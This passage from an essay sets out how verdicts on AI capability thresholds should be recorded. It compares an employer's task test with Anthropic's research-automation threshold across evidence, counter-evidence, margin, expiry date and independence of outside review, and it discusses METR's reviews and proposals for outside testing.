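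| Entry | Employer | Anthropic's research threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | This version completes more than 63% of logged tasks at the first attempt, for up to $100 each | Progress has doubled or will double, plausibly in large part because of automation |
| Evidence | 75% of 200 new tasks, with a 95% interval of about 68% to 81% | Unpublished forecasts and the overall rate of progress; METR's AECI ratio of 1.9 |
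| Strongest counter-evidence | The system failed 9 of the 20 easiest tasks | A ratio of 1.4 with all developers included; possible delayed gains from reasoning training |
| Margin | The interval starts about 5 points above the mark | None stated, and METR's interval runs from below the mark to above it |
| Expiry date | Six months, or the next version if sooner | None stated |
| Outside reviewer | An engineer from another company, who saw every result and could publish freely | METR, which saw forecasts but could not publish them, and which reported before the determination |

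The entry for counter-evidence should give the fact most likely to change a critic's mind, stated as strongly as that critic would state it. In the employer's case, nine failures on easy tasks don't overturn the verdict, but the team leads can use them to decide which work to check. An honest entry in Anthropic's August report would have stated that one of its own indicators stood at 1.97.

An expiry date matters most for a verdict of "not met", since systems keep improving after the test. If a system scores 57% against a pass mark of 63% and scores are rising by 3 points a month, the verdict should expire within two months. It should expire sooner if the developer releases a new version or someone finds a better way of prompting the old one. If a verdict of "met" rests on a forecast, the company compares the forecast with what happened when the verdict expires.

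The last entry should include who chose and paid the reviewer, what the reviewer saw, and whether the company could veto or cut the review. The phrase "independently reviewed" describes both of METR's autumn reviews, but in one the reviewers read a single report and in the other they spent eleven weeks inside the company.

Outsiders can check some verdicts more fully than others. Anyone can redo the arithmetic for Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic published the scores and the marks, but repeating the trial would require a version of the model without its safeguards. For the research threshold, outsiders can follow released models on the public ECI, but they can't see the forecasts or the full results for unreleased models. Only Anthropic and METR have therefore been able to weigh most of the important evidence.

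Anthropic currently decides which outsiders see its evidence and how much of it they can publish, though others could get access. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can ask for an outside review of a risk report, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report. Mowshowitz also backs a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena the full METR report. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require outside testing and put evaluators inside AI companies.
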